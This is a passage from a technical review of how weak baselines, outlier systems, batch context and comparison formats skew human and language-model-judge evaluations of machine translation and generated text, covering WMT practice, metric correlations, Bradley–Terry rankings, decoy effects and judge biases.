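When raters scored unconnected sentences, nearly every batch could include output from every system. This was impossible when they scored whole documents, because a batch held at most 100 sentences, of which up to 70 came from the sampled documents and the rest were quality checks. There were often ten or more systems, and many documents were longer than ten sentences, so a batch had room for only some of the systems. The organisers drew documents at random from a single pool covering all the systems, so chance determined which systems appeared together in a batch.

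In the 2019 English-to-Lithuanian evaluation, for example, MSRA-MASS-c, a system from Microsoft Research Asia, and Online-A, an anonymous online translator, each appeared in 44 batches. The human translation was in 29 of MSRA-MASS-c's batches but only 19 of Online-A's. If the human translation made up a fifth of a batch and scored 30 points higher than the average machine translation, it would raise the batch's average by 6 points. Appearing with it more often would then lower MSRA-MASS-c's score relative to Online-A's by roughly 1.4 points out of 100. That is enough to reverse the order of two systems with close scores but not two with very different scores, which fits the kinds of change that Knowles found.

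The systems were also scored on different documents. Some of the Lithuanian documents were easy for most systems and others were hard for nearly all of them, so a system could score badly because it was given the hard ones. Standardising the scores doesn't solve this, because a rater's average combines easy and hard documents from several systems.

This second problem can change the order of the systems even without a baseline. Lo and Knowles (2023), in *Data Sampling and (In)stability in Machine Translation Evaluation*, studied it by replacing the raters with automatic measures, which give a sentence the same score whatever else is in the batch. They ranked systems on a sample of the test set and compared the order with the ranking on the whole set. When they drew whole documents separately for each system, a typical simulation changed the order in 27 of 35 rankings under COMET-20, a trained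 measure, and in 33 of 43 under chrF, which counts shared strings of characters.

Lo and Knowles proposed taking the same proportion of each document, for instance a continuous 40%, and having people rate that excerpt for every system. This reduced the typical number of changed rankings to 18 of 35 and 20 of 43. The method gave every system the same sentences and also covered more documents. The wider coverage may have helped more, since on a smaller group of rankings, randomly chosen single sentences gave about the same stability as the proposed method, even though each system had a different set of sentences.

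In *Test Set Sampling Affects System Rankings*, Knowles and Lo (2022) used an expanded human evaluation to study the problem for English to Inuktitut translation. Rating every system on the same excerpts doesn't by itself make z-scores fair, because one system's output can still share a batch with better or worse competitors than another's.

### What WMT changed

In 2022, WMT began using shared excerpts of up to ten consecutive sentences for 12 translation directions, while seven others still used whole documents drawn separately for each system. Lo and Knowles found the shared excerpts about as stable as their own proposal, though the excerpts contained too much text from short documents.

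Since 2024, professionals have scored most of the translations with error span annotation. In 2025, Kocmi and colleagues used this method for all but two of the language pairs with human evaluation, and provided the source texts as whole documents of several paragraphs. The 2025 results discussed above are on the 0-to-100 scale, so the average of a batch can't distort them as it does z-scores. Without standardisation, however, harsh raters can still skew the scores. Having two sets of ratings for each translation reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

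WMT (2026) announced bigger changes before that year's evaluation. Human raters would see several translations together and would cover all the systems, not only those that did well on automatic measures, though the organisers reserved the right to exclude "obviously bad outlier systems". To keep the cost down, they planned to adjust the sampling as results came in, so that weaker systems would gradually get fewer ratings, as WMT (2026) explained to entrants in another of its contests.

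*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how such sampling can work. Every system first gets a few ratings. After that, a system's chance of being rated next could, for example, be proportional to 1 divided by its current rank, so that the leader gets ten times as many ratings as the system in tenth place. This gives more precise scores to the systems people care about most, but it brings back the risk of comparing systems on different texts. If the hardest texts come first, a system that drops out early has been rated only on hard ones.

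Their remedy is to estimate the missing scores from the model

score = quality of the system + difficulty of the text + noise

and then average every system over the same texts. Suppose system A scores 80 on an easy text and 60 on a hard one, while system B scores 65 on the hard one and is never rated on the easy one. The raw averages are 70 for A and 65 for B. But B did 5 points better than A on the text they share, so the model predicts an 85 for B on the easy text. B's average becomes 75, and it overtakes A.

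The model has no term for the other translations a rater sees, and the leading systems will increasingly appear beside each other. In the English-to-Japanese experiment with professional translators, Zouhar and colleagues found that a translation scored about half a point lower out of 100 when a stronger one was on the screen. The drop was largest, at 1.4 points, when raters saw three translations and the other two were better on average.

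That experiment grouped translations at random, so the effect should have largely cancelled out in the averages. It might not cancel out under WMT's planned sampling. The leading systems would then all score slightly lower, which would mainly narrow their lead over middling systems. A half-point disadvantage would rarely change the order of systems that are far apart, but the top two machine translation systems in the Japanese experiment were only 0.3 points apart when raters saw one translation at a time.

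Knowles had suggested other remedies, including calibration sets and batches that contain every system's version of the same document. Such batches would ensure that all systems are rated together, rather than alongside different competitors. These remedies would also make batches longer or more repetitive.

### How one bad system can flatter an automatic measure

The choice of systems also affects which automatic measures of quality, usually called metrics, look trustworthy. WMT runs a contest for metrics and for years ranked them by how closely their scores for whole systems followed the human scores. It used Pearson's correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

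One very weak system can produce a high correlation almost alone. Suppose a metric's scores for 20 ordinary systems have nothing to do with the human scores, and a further system lies D standard deviations below their average on both. The correlation over all N systems is then

r = D² / (D² + N)

With N = 21 and D = 10, that gives 0.83. The metric appears able to rank the other 20 systems, but it has only separated them from one terrible system, which is usually easy to identify without a metric.

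Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found an extreme case of this in the 2019 contest. Two of the 22 systems in the English-to-German evaluation were outliers, and one of them, en-de-task, was much worse than the rest.

| Metric | Correlation with human scores, all 22 systems | Correlation without the two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
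| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

YiSi-2 compares a translation with the source text, without a human reference. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.92 across all systems, which would normally suggest that researchers could use it to compare them. Without the outliers, it was useless for ranking the remaining 20 systems. BLEU's correlation fell less, but enough to show that ESIM, a trained metric that had seemed only slightly better, was clearly better. For English to Kazakh, BLEU's correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when the outliers were removed.

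Mathur and colleagues identified outliers by dividing the distance of each system's human score from the median by 1.483 times the median of those distances. They removed a system if the result was above 2.5, whether its score was above or below the median. They used medians because an outlier shifts the mean and inflates the standard deviation, which can hide the outlier. Z-scores show the same weakness in Knowles's batches.

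An outlier can also make a metric look worse. In the Gujarati-to-English evaluation, most metrics scored the outlier too high, and removing it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. But removing it also hides a real error in the metrics' scores, so it makes sense to report the correlation both with and without outliers.

Calculating the correlation for only the best few systems is also risky. For German to English, BLEU's correlation with the human scores was perfect for the systems ranked second to fifth but −1 for the top four. When four systems are nearly equal, small errors in their human scores can produce almost any correlation. Mathur and colleagues found this instability in small groups of systems at every level of quality.

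By 2025, the contest used a different measure for whole systems, *soft pairwise accuracy*. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), which describes Google's entry, also reports it. For each pair of systems, the measure compares the confidence that one is better based on the metric's scores with the confidence based on the raters' scores. A single outlier can't dominate this measure, because it appears in only 20 of the 210 pairs among 21 systems. A metric that orders those 20 pairs correctly and the rest at random will get about 55% of all pairs right, compared with 50% if it orders every pair at random.

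For its 2026 contest, WMT (2026) planned to again rank metrics by their correlation with human scores, both for individual passages and for larger amounts of text. Keeping or excluding a broken translation system could therefore also affect which metric wins.

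## Do side-by-side and pairwise judgments avoid the problem?

If scores depend on what else raters see, an obvious remedy is to show them the texts together and ask for a comparison. The baseline's effect then depends on the format. When raters score two texts on the same screen, the baseline may raise or lower the other text's score. When they score texts relative to a standard text with a set value, a baseline used as the standard determines the unit of measurement. When they only choose the better of two texts, the baseline's strength affects how often the other system wins.

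### Scoring two texts together

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators evaluate news translations from WMT 2023 in three formats. In the first, the translators marked and classified errors in one translation at a time. In the second, they did the same for two translations shown together. In the third, they only indicated which of two translations was better and whether it was much better. The same three people judged each translation in every format. The study covered five pairs of systems for Chinese to English and five for English to German.

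| Measure | Chinese to English, one at a time | Chinese to English, two together | English to German, one at a time | English to German, two together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between translators (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.2178 | 0.2510 | 0.2345 | 0.3594 |
| Consistency, systems shown together | 27% | 68% | 45% | 79% |
| Consistency, systems not shown together | 27% | 47% | 46% | 64% |

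Agreement means translators favoured the same translation in a pair, or both rated the pair as equal. Consistency is how often a translator marked the same words when the same error appeared in two systems' output. Both measures improved when translators saw two translations together. When they only chose the better one, agreement was 0.2380 for Chinese to English and 0.2402 for English to German, so for English to German most of the gain came from marking errors side by side.

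The translators evaluated translations one at a time in 2023 and side by side in 2024. An extra year of practice could explain why consistency also rose for systems they didn't see together, although Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations made them more alert to errors in general. Practice alone wouldn't explain why consistency rose about twice as much for systems shown on the same screen.

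The format had little effect on which system ranked higher. For Chinese to English, all five pairs had the same order in all three formats. For English to German, the order of one pair reversed when translators only chose the better translation, but that difference wasn't significant.

GPT-4 appeared in two of the English-to-German pairs, once with ONLINE-W, an anonymous online translator, and once with a human translation. Its standardised error score, where lower is better, was −0.27 when translators saw its output alone, −0.29 beside ONLINE-W and −0.31 beside the human translation. Song and colleagues conclude that side-by-side evaluation doesn't compromise the evaluation of individual systems. But ONLINE-W and the human translation were about equally good, at −0.35 and −0.32, so there was little reason to expect GPT-4's score to depend on which one appeared beside it.

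The crowdworkers who rated GPT-2's stories scored them much lower beside human stories than alone. In the translation study, by contrast, the human lead over GPT-4 shrank from 0.08 to 0.01 when translators saw both translations. One likely reason is that the translators only marked errors, and fixed weights were used to turn those errors into a score, so they never had to decide how good a text was overall. The crowdworkers had only a five-point scale with labels at the ends. The gap in quality between GPT-4 and the human translators was also much smaller than the gap between GPT-2 and human writers. Even so, when translators only had to choose between the two translations, they significantly preferred the human one, perhaps because of qualities that don't count as errors.

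Song and colleagues chose systems that an automatic measure rated as similar, so they never tested a very weak partner. The translators still found some pairs unequal. For Chinese to English, ONLINE-W scored 0.02 alone, while its partner, a version of Meta's NLLB translation model, scored a much worse 0.48. ONLINE-W scored 0.02 again when rated beside this weaker partner. This is only mild evidence against a contrast effect, because z-scores would hide any general change in strictness.

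In the English-to-Japanese experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, a stronger neighbour slightly lowered a translation's score, but the number of translations per screen had a larger effect. When raters saw one translation at a time, scores for different systems' translations differed by 22.2 points on average. When they saw two to four at a time, the average difference was 12.9 to 15.0 points for translations on the same screen and 17.8 to 19.6 points for translations on different screens.

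Zouhar and colleagues interpret the smaller differences as greater consistency. The differences could also be smaller because raters hesitate to give neighbouring translations very different scores. Psychologists found this effect, called assimilation, when people rated faces in pairs. Under assimilation, however, a stronger neighbour should raise a translation's score, not lower it.

The human translation also rose from fifth of ten when raters saw translations alone to third when they saw three or four together. It scored 1.0 point below Cohere's Command A when shown alone and 3.2 points above it when raters saw three at once. This fits the evaluability hypothesis if the human translator's strengths were hard to notice without an alternative, though gaps this small could also be due to chance. A side-by-side layout might therefore change the order of systems with similar scores, even if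 the quality of the other translations shown has almost no effect.

### Scoring against a standard text

In *magnitude estimation*, the rater sees a reference sentence with a set value, say 100, and scores other sentences in proportion to it. A sentence that seems twice as good gets 200, and one that seems half as good gets 50. The scale has no upper limit, so raters can always give a better sentence a higher score.

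If people could do this perfectly, the choice of standard would change only the units. Suppose two texts have true qualities of 40 and 60. They would score 200 and 300 against a standard with a quality of 20, and 80 and 120 against a standard of 50. Either way, the better text scores 1.5 times as high, but scores from studies that used different standards can't be compared directly.

A near-unreadable standard makes this much harder. Suppose one rater thinks the gibberish has a quality of 1 and another thinks it has a quality of 2. They agree that a third text has a quality of 60, but the first gives it 6,000 and the second 3,000. If they had put the standard's quality at 50 and 51 instead, their scores would have been 120 and about 118. Researchers can correct for different units if every rater scores the same texts, but it is easier to avoid a nearly worthless standard.

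*RankME* combines magnitude estimation with a side-by-side layout. Raters see the outputs of several systems for the same input and score them relative to each other. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) tested it on three systems that turn structured data into short texts, using 100 outputs from each and three crowdworkers per output. They compared it with a six-point Likert scale and plain magnitude estimation.

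| Intraclass correlation | Likert scale | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness, rated separately | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality, rated separately | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Overall quality, rated with the other criteria | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

When workers rated one criterion per task, they agreed with each other most using RankME. When they rated all criteria at once, they agreed less on overall quality with RankME than with plain magnitude estimation. Only RankME scores clearly separated all three systems on overall quality, but only plain magnitude estimation separated them on informativeness. Novikova and colleagues compared rating formats rather than reference sentences, so their results don't show how a bad reference sentence would affect the scores.

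The organisers of the E2E NLG Challenge, a contest for programs of this kind, then used RankME to evaluate 20 systems and a baseline (*Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*, 2019). Workers scored five systems' outputs at a time. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018) reports 4,239 of these five-way comparisons for naturalness and 2,979 for quality.

The organisers turned the comparisons into a ranking with TrueSkill, an algorithm that updates its estimate of each system's strength after every result, and updates it more when the result is surprising. TrueSkill used only wins, losses and ties, so it didn't matter whether a worker's scores were all high or all low. A system's results could still depend on which opponents it happened to face, as they did in WMT's old five-way rankings, but TrueSkill is designed to allow for the opponents' strength.

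The E2E baseline was in the second-best group for both naturalness and quality, along with most of the other systems, so it was far from very weak.

### Choosing the better of two

A rater who only picks the better text gives no scores, so they can't score generously or harshly, or spread scores over a scale. A very bad text elsewhere in the task can't inflate the other texts' scores either, though it could still change which qualities the rater pays attention to.

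The results still depend on the opponents, and the standard way to allow for this is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each system one strength, s. If P is the probability that A beats B, then

log(P / (1 − P)) = s_A − s_B

The left side is the *log-odds* of a win. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The model implies that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B two times for every loss, and B beats C three times for every loss, A should beat C six times for every loss, or 86% of the time, even if no rater has compared the two.

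The Bradley–Terry model handles a baseline that always loses well. In the earlier example, system D lost every comparison, which inflated A's raw win rate. In a Bradley–Terry fit, D's estimated strength would keep falling until its losses had no influence on the other estimates, so A's strength relative to B and C would stay the same.

### Why a win rate against a weak baseline says little

Many evaluations never compare the systems of interest directly, and instead report how often each one beats a fixed opponent. Suppose A is better than B by 0.5 in log-odds, so that A would win 62.2% of direct comparisons. If p_A and p_B are their win rates against the fixed opponent, the number of comparisons needed for each system is approximately

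n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power).

| Strength of the fixed opponent | A's win rate | B's win rate | Comparisons per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to B | 62.2% | 50.0% | 254 |
| 2 below B | 92.4% | 88.1% | 730 |
| 4 below B | 98.9% | 98.2% | 4,570 |

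A is better than B by the same amount in every row, but against the weakest opponent both systems win almost every time, so their win rates differ by less than one percentage point. Win rates close to 100% vary less by chance, which helps a little. From the first row to the last, the variance in the formula's numerator falls by a factor of 17, but the squared gap in the denominator falls by a factor of about 306, so the researchers need 18 times as many comparisons.

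Careless raters make a weak baseline even less useful. If raters click at random in 4% of comparisons, the requirement in the first row rises from 254 to about 276, while the one in the last row rises from 4,570 to about 11,400 because most of the weak baseline's few wins would then be mistakes.

An opponent that is far too strong causes a similar problem. If it is 4 above B, A wins 2.9% of the time and B wins 1.8%. Telling them apart then takes about 2,820 comparisons per system. Comparing A directly with B, without a fixed opponent, takes the fewest comparisons, about 130 in total, against 508 with an opponent equal to B and over 9,000 with the weakest one. A fixed opponent mainly saves work when there are many systems. The next section covers tests that used language models as judges to examine how the choice of opponent affects the ranking of systems.

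A 98% win rate against a trigram model is good evidence that the trigram model is weak, but it doesn't show whether the winning system is better than one with a 97% win rate in a different paper.

### When one strength per system isn't enough

The calculation above assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is right. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested it on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbot answers. They found that votes between closely related chatbots were more one-sided than Bradley–Terry predicts. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but the two chatbots' results against shared opponents implied only 60.3%.

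For different versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76). The factor was 1.26 for different sizes of a model from the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. Results from a smaller set of newer votes were in the same direction but less conclusive.

Bakshi and colleagues think this happens because near-copies share most of their quirks, so people compare them on the few details that differ. Unrelated answers differ in many ways, so choosing between them is more a matter of taste. Voters also declared ties more often between versions of the same model (44% of votes, against 35% for unrelated models), so they either saw no difference or saw a clear one.

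Adjusting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. The effect matters more to researchers who want to know whether their new version beats the old one, or whether a component they removed was useful. Comparing both versions with a third system would tend to understate the difference.

Bakshi and colleagues used simulations based on their fitted model to estimate a new version's win rate against its predecessor. With 1,000 votes, the typical error was 3.0 percentage points when the new version faced other opponents and 1.5 when it faced its predecessor directly. With 3,000 votes, the error fell to 0.9 points for direct votes but only to 2.7 for votes against other opponents, because more of those votes can't remove the bias.

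### Decoys

Raters sometimes choose from or rank three or more texts at once. The Bradley–Terry model then needs a further assumption, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) explains that under this assumption, adding a third, unrelated option shouldn't affect the preference between the original two. If the assumption holds, a baseline on the same screen can't change how often raters prefer A to B.

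Marketing researchers have long reported a violation called the *decoy effect*, or attraction effect. When people choose between A and B, adding a third option that resembles B but is clearly worse makes them more likely to choose B. *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Eickhoff, 2018) looked for this effect in judgments of text. Crowdworkers ranked three documents by how relevant they were to a search topic. Document A was relevant, and the other two were not. The third document was either worse than B but similarly worded, or unlike both A and B.

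Workers ranked B first 35% of the time when it was shown with the worse lookalike, but only 12% of the time when it was shown with the unrelated document. Changing the text that was meant to be the worst on the screen had a large effect, although A still came first most often.

The lookalike may also have misled workers about what the searcher wanted. A worker who was unsure what the topic meant might reasonably have concluded that the searcher wanted whatever two of the three documents covered. Eickhoff chose the decoys with a word-matching formula, so workers may not always have seen them as worse.

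In a larger experiment, labels from the decoy task matched expert judgments 71% of the time, compared with 79% when workers judged one document at a time. But the two tasks differed in more than the decoy, since workers in the decoy task had to put exactly one document first instead of saying whether a single document was relevant.

Data from ordinary web searches provide some support. *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analysed logs from three user studies covering 2,685 queries. People were more likely to click on a document, and rated it as more useful, when a similar but less relevant document appeared near it. People who knew less about the topic gave higher usefulness ratings. The studies did not assign decoys at random, so documents with a decoy may have differed from the rest in other ways.

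Outside text, the decoy effect has been hard to reproduce unless the options are described with numbers. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 19 studies with more natural options, such as drinks to taste and photographs of hotel rooms, and found no decoy effect in any of them. When they offered people diluted grape Kool-Aid as well as the normal grape and cherry, the share choosing normal grape fell from 53% to 39%.

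They also tested the role of numbers directly by having people choose between a safe gamble and a risky one, with or without a decoy that resembled the risky gamble. The decoy raised the risky gamble's share of choices from 14% to 28% when the chances of winning appeared as percentages, but only from 24% to 26% when they appeared as the shaded part of a wheel.

Frederick and colleagues reproduced an earlier study's decoy effect with its original materials, which described options in both numbers and words, but not with the words alone. In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014), only 11 of 91 attempts to produce the effect yielded a reliable one, and verbal descriptions made it smaller.

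These were choices between products rather than judgments of writing, and a decoy can also fail because people don't notice that it is worse. Still, generated texts don't come with numerical scores for qualities such as coherence, so Eickhoff's large effect may not carry over to stories or summaries.

The best evidence on generated text comes from Bakshi and colleagues' reanalysis of PRISM, a set of conversations in which people saw up to four chatbot answers on one screen and rated each on a slider. When the screen included a near-copy of one model, that model sometimes did worse against unrelated ones, presumably because the near-copy took first places it would otherwise have won. This is the reverse of a decoy effect. It was clear only for Claude 2.0 and 2.1, where the odds of choosing an unrelated model over one of the pair rose by a factor of about 1.5. The reanalysis doesn't test decoys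 directly, since the near-copy didn't have to be the worse of the two.

A trigram story would probably make a poor decoy, because it doesn't resemble one of the other stories much more than the rest. An ablated version of the researchers' own system is a better candidate, since it writes like the full version and is usually worse. Including it would help the full version against its rivals if raters react as Eickhoff's did, but would take first places from the full version if they react as people did to the two Claude models. When raters see only two texts at a time, they don't see the ablated version while comparing the full version with a rival.

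## Do language models used as judges show the same dependence?

Language models now do much of the rating that people used to do, and researchers usually check these judges against human rankings. Model judges also make it easy to run an experiment that is hard to find for human raters. A researcher can have the same judge score the same text twice in separate prompts, changing only the other texts, and the first score can't influence the second. The results aren't evidence about human psychology, because a model computes each score from everything earlier in the prompt and so may depend on context for reasons that don't apply to people.

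### Changing the fixed opponent

Benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use a model judge to compare every system's answers with those of one fixed opponent, then rank the systems by how often they win. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) used answers from 22 models from 2024 and 2025 to Arena-Hard's 750 prompts, of which 500 are mostly technical and 250 ask for creative writing. Each of five model judges compared every pair of models on every prompt, for 866,250 comparisons in total. The researchers could then work out the ranking each model would produce as the fixed opponent and compare it with the ranking based on all pairs.

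They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table shows some results for one judge, DeepSeek-V3.

| Fixed opponent | Agreement with full ranking | Pairs of models in a different order (of 231) | Agreement with human ranking | Informative comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (mid-ranked) | .957 | 5 | .514 | 57.8% |
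| o3 Mini | .948 | 6 | .486 | 61.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | .905 | 11 | .581 | 59.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (weak) | .827 | 20 | .448 | 50.9% |
| o3 (strongest) | .818 | 21 | .324 | 45.5% |

The last column gives the percentage of prompts that are informative about two models, meaning that the models get different verdicts against the opponent, averaged over all pairs of models. The judge's five possible verdicts are a clear win, a slight win, a tie, a slight loss and a clear loss. Across the 22 opponents, the percentage of informative prompts explained 59% of the variation in agreement with the full ranking.

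The strongest and weakest opponents make poor baselines because win rates against them cluster near 0% or 100%, as in the previous section's calculations. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, no other model beat o3. Those prompts could still count as informative when one model lost clearly and another only slightly, but the rankings used only wins, ties and losses. The 45.5% figure therefore overstates how much o3 helped to rank the other models.

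Suppose one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts that separate them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that a one-sided test needs 617 such prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Getting that many requires 1,012 prompts in total with the most informative opponent and 1,372 with o3, both more than Arena-Hard has.

o3 was the worst opponent for all five judges, with agreement between .662 and .818. The results for the weak opponent were less consistent. Llama 4 Maverick did better than average with two of the judges (.922 and .905), perhaps because they didn't rank it so low. A repeat with 11 models on AlpacaEval's prompts included a much weaker one, Falcon 40B from 2023. With Falcon as the opponent, agreement with the full ranking was only .600, against .964 for the best opponents. That is 11 of 55 pairs in a different order instead of one.

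Agreement with people is harder to interpret. The human ranking came from votes on Chatbot Arena, and even DeepSeek-V3's full ranking agreed with it at only .495. Six single opponents did better than that, so much of the disagreement comes from the judge or from chance. Only o3 was far below the other opponents. (The paper's text gives a gap of 0.19 between the best and worst opponents, but its results table gives 0.257.)

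The choice of judge mattered about as much as the choice of opponent. Agreement between each judge's full ranking and the human ranking ranged from .333 to .514. This comparison is slightly biased towards showing a larger effect for opponents, because 22 opponents have more chances to produce an extreme result than five judges.

The explanation for o3's poor results as a baseline could also apply to human raters. If people also preferred o3's answer on most prompts, their comparisons with o3 would be just as poor at separating the other models.

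### Inconsistent preferences

A mid-ranked opponent can still produce a misleading ranking if the judge's preferences are *non-transitive*, meaning that it prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for this in 20 models' answers to AlpacaEval's prompts. In four groups of three models, GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4% to 8% of prompts, most often when all three models were about equally good. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge, the rate was 21% to 22.9%. Part of the cause was *position bias*, in which a judge's choice depends on which answer comes first. But GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were sometimes non-transitive even on prompts where the order of the answers didn't affect its choices.

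These inconsistencies largely averaged out over the whole set of prompts, and no three models formed a cycle. The win rates still didn't quite fit the Bradley–Terry model. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o split their comparisons with each other evenly, so they should have had equal win rates against Claude 3 Opus, but they won 72% and 68%. Bakshi and colleagues found a similar misfit in human votes.

When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the fixed opponent, only 20% of models had the same rank in every ranking. On average, any two rankings gave 61% of models the same rank. Non-transitive preferences are probably only part of the reason, because very strong and very weak opponents would also have made the rankings less precise, and a single swap changes the ranks of two models. Comparing all pairs of models instead modestly raised agreement with Chatbot Arena, from .821 to .863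 after an adjustment for answer length. The number of pairs ordered differently from Chatbot Arena fell from 17 to 13 of 190.

### Texts judged in one batch

Asking a model to score many texts in one prompt saves money and resembles how a person works through an annotation batch. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested whether a text's score depends on the rest of its batch. They had five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters score each text alone and in three random batches of 25. The models scored 2,000 texts for each of three tasks: judging how harmful a comment is, whether a student's science answer is correct, and how many stars a reviewer gave.

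Placing the same items in a new random batch changed 11% to 22% of the judges' decisions about harm and student answers. Renaming the labels in the prompt or rewording the instructions changed at most 8.4%. One judge marked a student's answer correct when it was graded alone, partially correct in two batches and correct again in a third, although the prompt stated that each answer is graded on its own. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions.

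Batching hardly changed accuracy, which the researchers measured with AUROC. For the harm task, AUROC is the chance that a comment people consider harmful gets a higher score than one they don't, with ties counting as half. Batching changed it by between −0.033 and +0.010 for the five main models. Small changes in score can still reverse many decisions near a threshold. In Xie and Alanwar's statistical model, if half of the texts pass the threshold, context that accounts for 1% of the variance in scores reverses 4.5% of decisions, and context that accounts for 10% reverses 14.4%.

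AUROC does not change when scores shift but the order of the texts stays the same. The judge Gemma-4 was much more lenient when it scored comments in batches, flagging 31% as harmful compared with 49% when it scored them alone, yet its AUROC rose only slightly, from 0.827 to 0.835.

The other texts in the batch accounted for only 11% to 22% of the variation between batches. The order of the texts and the position of the one being judged accounted for most of the rest. The researchers also edited the judges' output partway through a batch. Swapping in the scores from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and swapping in that batch's texts changed 9% to 26%. The judge's own earlier scores therefore affect its decisions, as the texts do. Mathur and colleagues similarly found that the previous score had a small influence on crowdworkers.

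On star ratings, a new batch changed only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions. This task was easy for the judges, with an AUROC of 0.96, so few reviews were close to the threshold. The written rating still changed for 16% to 21% of reviews, mostly by one star and without crossing the threshold.

Because the batches were random, this experiment doesn't show whether bad texts in the same batch raise or lower a text's score. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) by Chen, Liu and colleagues, which Xie and Alanwar cite, does show a direction. When either relevant or irrelevant documents were placed before the ones being judged, judges rated a document as more relevant after irrelevant ones, which is a contrast effect.

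### Right and wrong answers in view

In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) also controlled the quality of the surrounding text. They had four language models answer 1,500 factual questions, then answer again after reading responses attributed to six people. The six responses were all correct, all wrong in the same way, or split evenly. Judges scored each second answer for truthfulness from 1 to 5, once with the six responses in the prompt and once without.

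The researchers estimated how the responses affected each judge with the model

tendency towards a high score = α(θ − β) + γd

Here θ is the quality of the answer, β is the judge's severity, and α is how sharply the judge separates good answers from bad ones. The last term applies only when the six responses are in the prompt, and d is 1 if they are correct, −1 if they are wrong and 0 if they are split. A positive γ means the judge scores an answer higher when the six responses are correct and lower when they are wrong, which resembles assimilation, while a negative γ means the reverse, which resembles contrast.

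| Judge | γ, common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | γ, academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | γ, science questions (ARC-Challenge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.64 | +0.32 | +0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.01 | +0.26 | +0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.45 |

The coefficients are in log-odds. If a TruthfulQA answer has a 50% chance of scoring at least 4 when judged without the responses, showing Mistral-7B correct responses raises that chance to 65%, and showing it wrong ones lowers it to 35%. With Gemma-2-9B, correct responses lower the chance to 42% and wrong ones raise it to 58%. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, which judged only the TruthfulQA answers, also had negative coefficients, of −0.10 and −0.17.

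Averaging a judge with a positive coefficient and one with a negative coefficient could hide the dependence altogether. The coefficients don't establish that any judge shows contrast or assimilation in the psychological sense, because the six responses also contain information about the question. The four judges in the table scored answers known to be correct at 3.91 on average and answers known to be wrong at 2.32. When the prompt included the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. A judge that lowers its score when shown six correct responses may therefore have detected a real mistake.

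Guerra and colleagues also caution that γ doesn't show whether a judge follows the six people, since the model doesn't account for whether the answer agrees with them. γ measures only the difference between right and wrong responses, so a judge that became equally harsh on both whenever other responses were present could still have a γ of zero.

### Scores in the prompt

A language model judge can also be influenced by scores already in the prompt or in its own output. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score news summaries for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance in a single output. Its coherence and consistency scores correlated at .979, compared with .315 for human experts. They concluded that each score anchors the next.

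The gap exaggerates the effect because the experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 for consistency, which leaves little variation to correlate with. A second test changed only the order of the criteria. Agreement between GPT-3.5 Turbo's coherence scores and the experts' was .400 when the model scored coherence first and .368 when it scored coherence last, so scoring it last reduced accuracy only slightly. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines a related risk in newer evaluation pipelines, where an earlier score stays in the prompt when a judge scores the text again.

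Researchers sometimes include a scored text in a judge's prompt on purpose, as they do with practice examples for people. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.4 on 1,753 prompts from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges. Each prompt has four responses, one of them correct. The judge scored each response separately, from 1 to 10, and succeeded if the correct one alone got the highest score.

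| Scored example in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Good response to another prompt in the same category | 72.4% |
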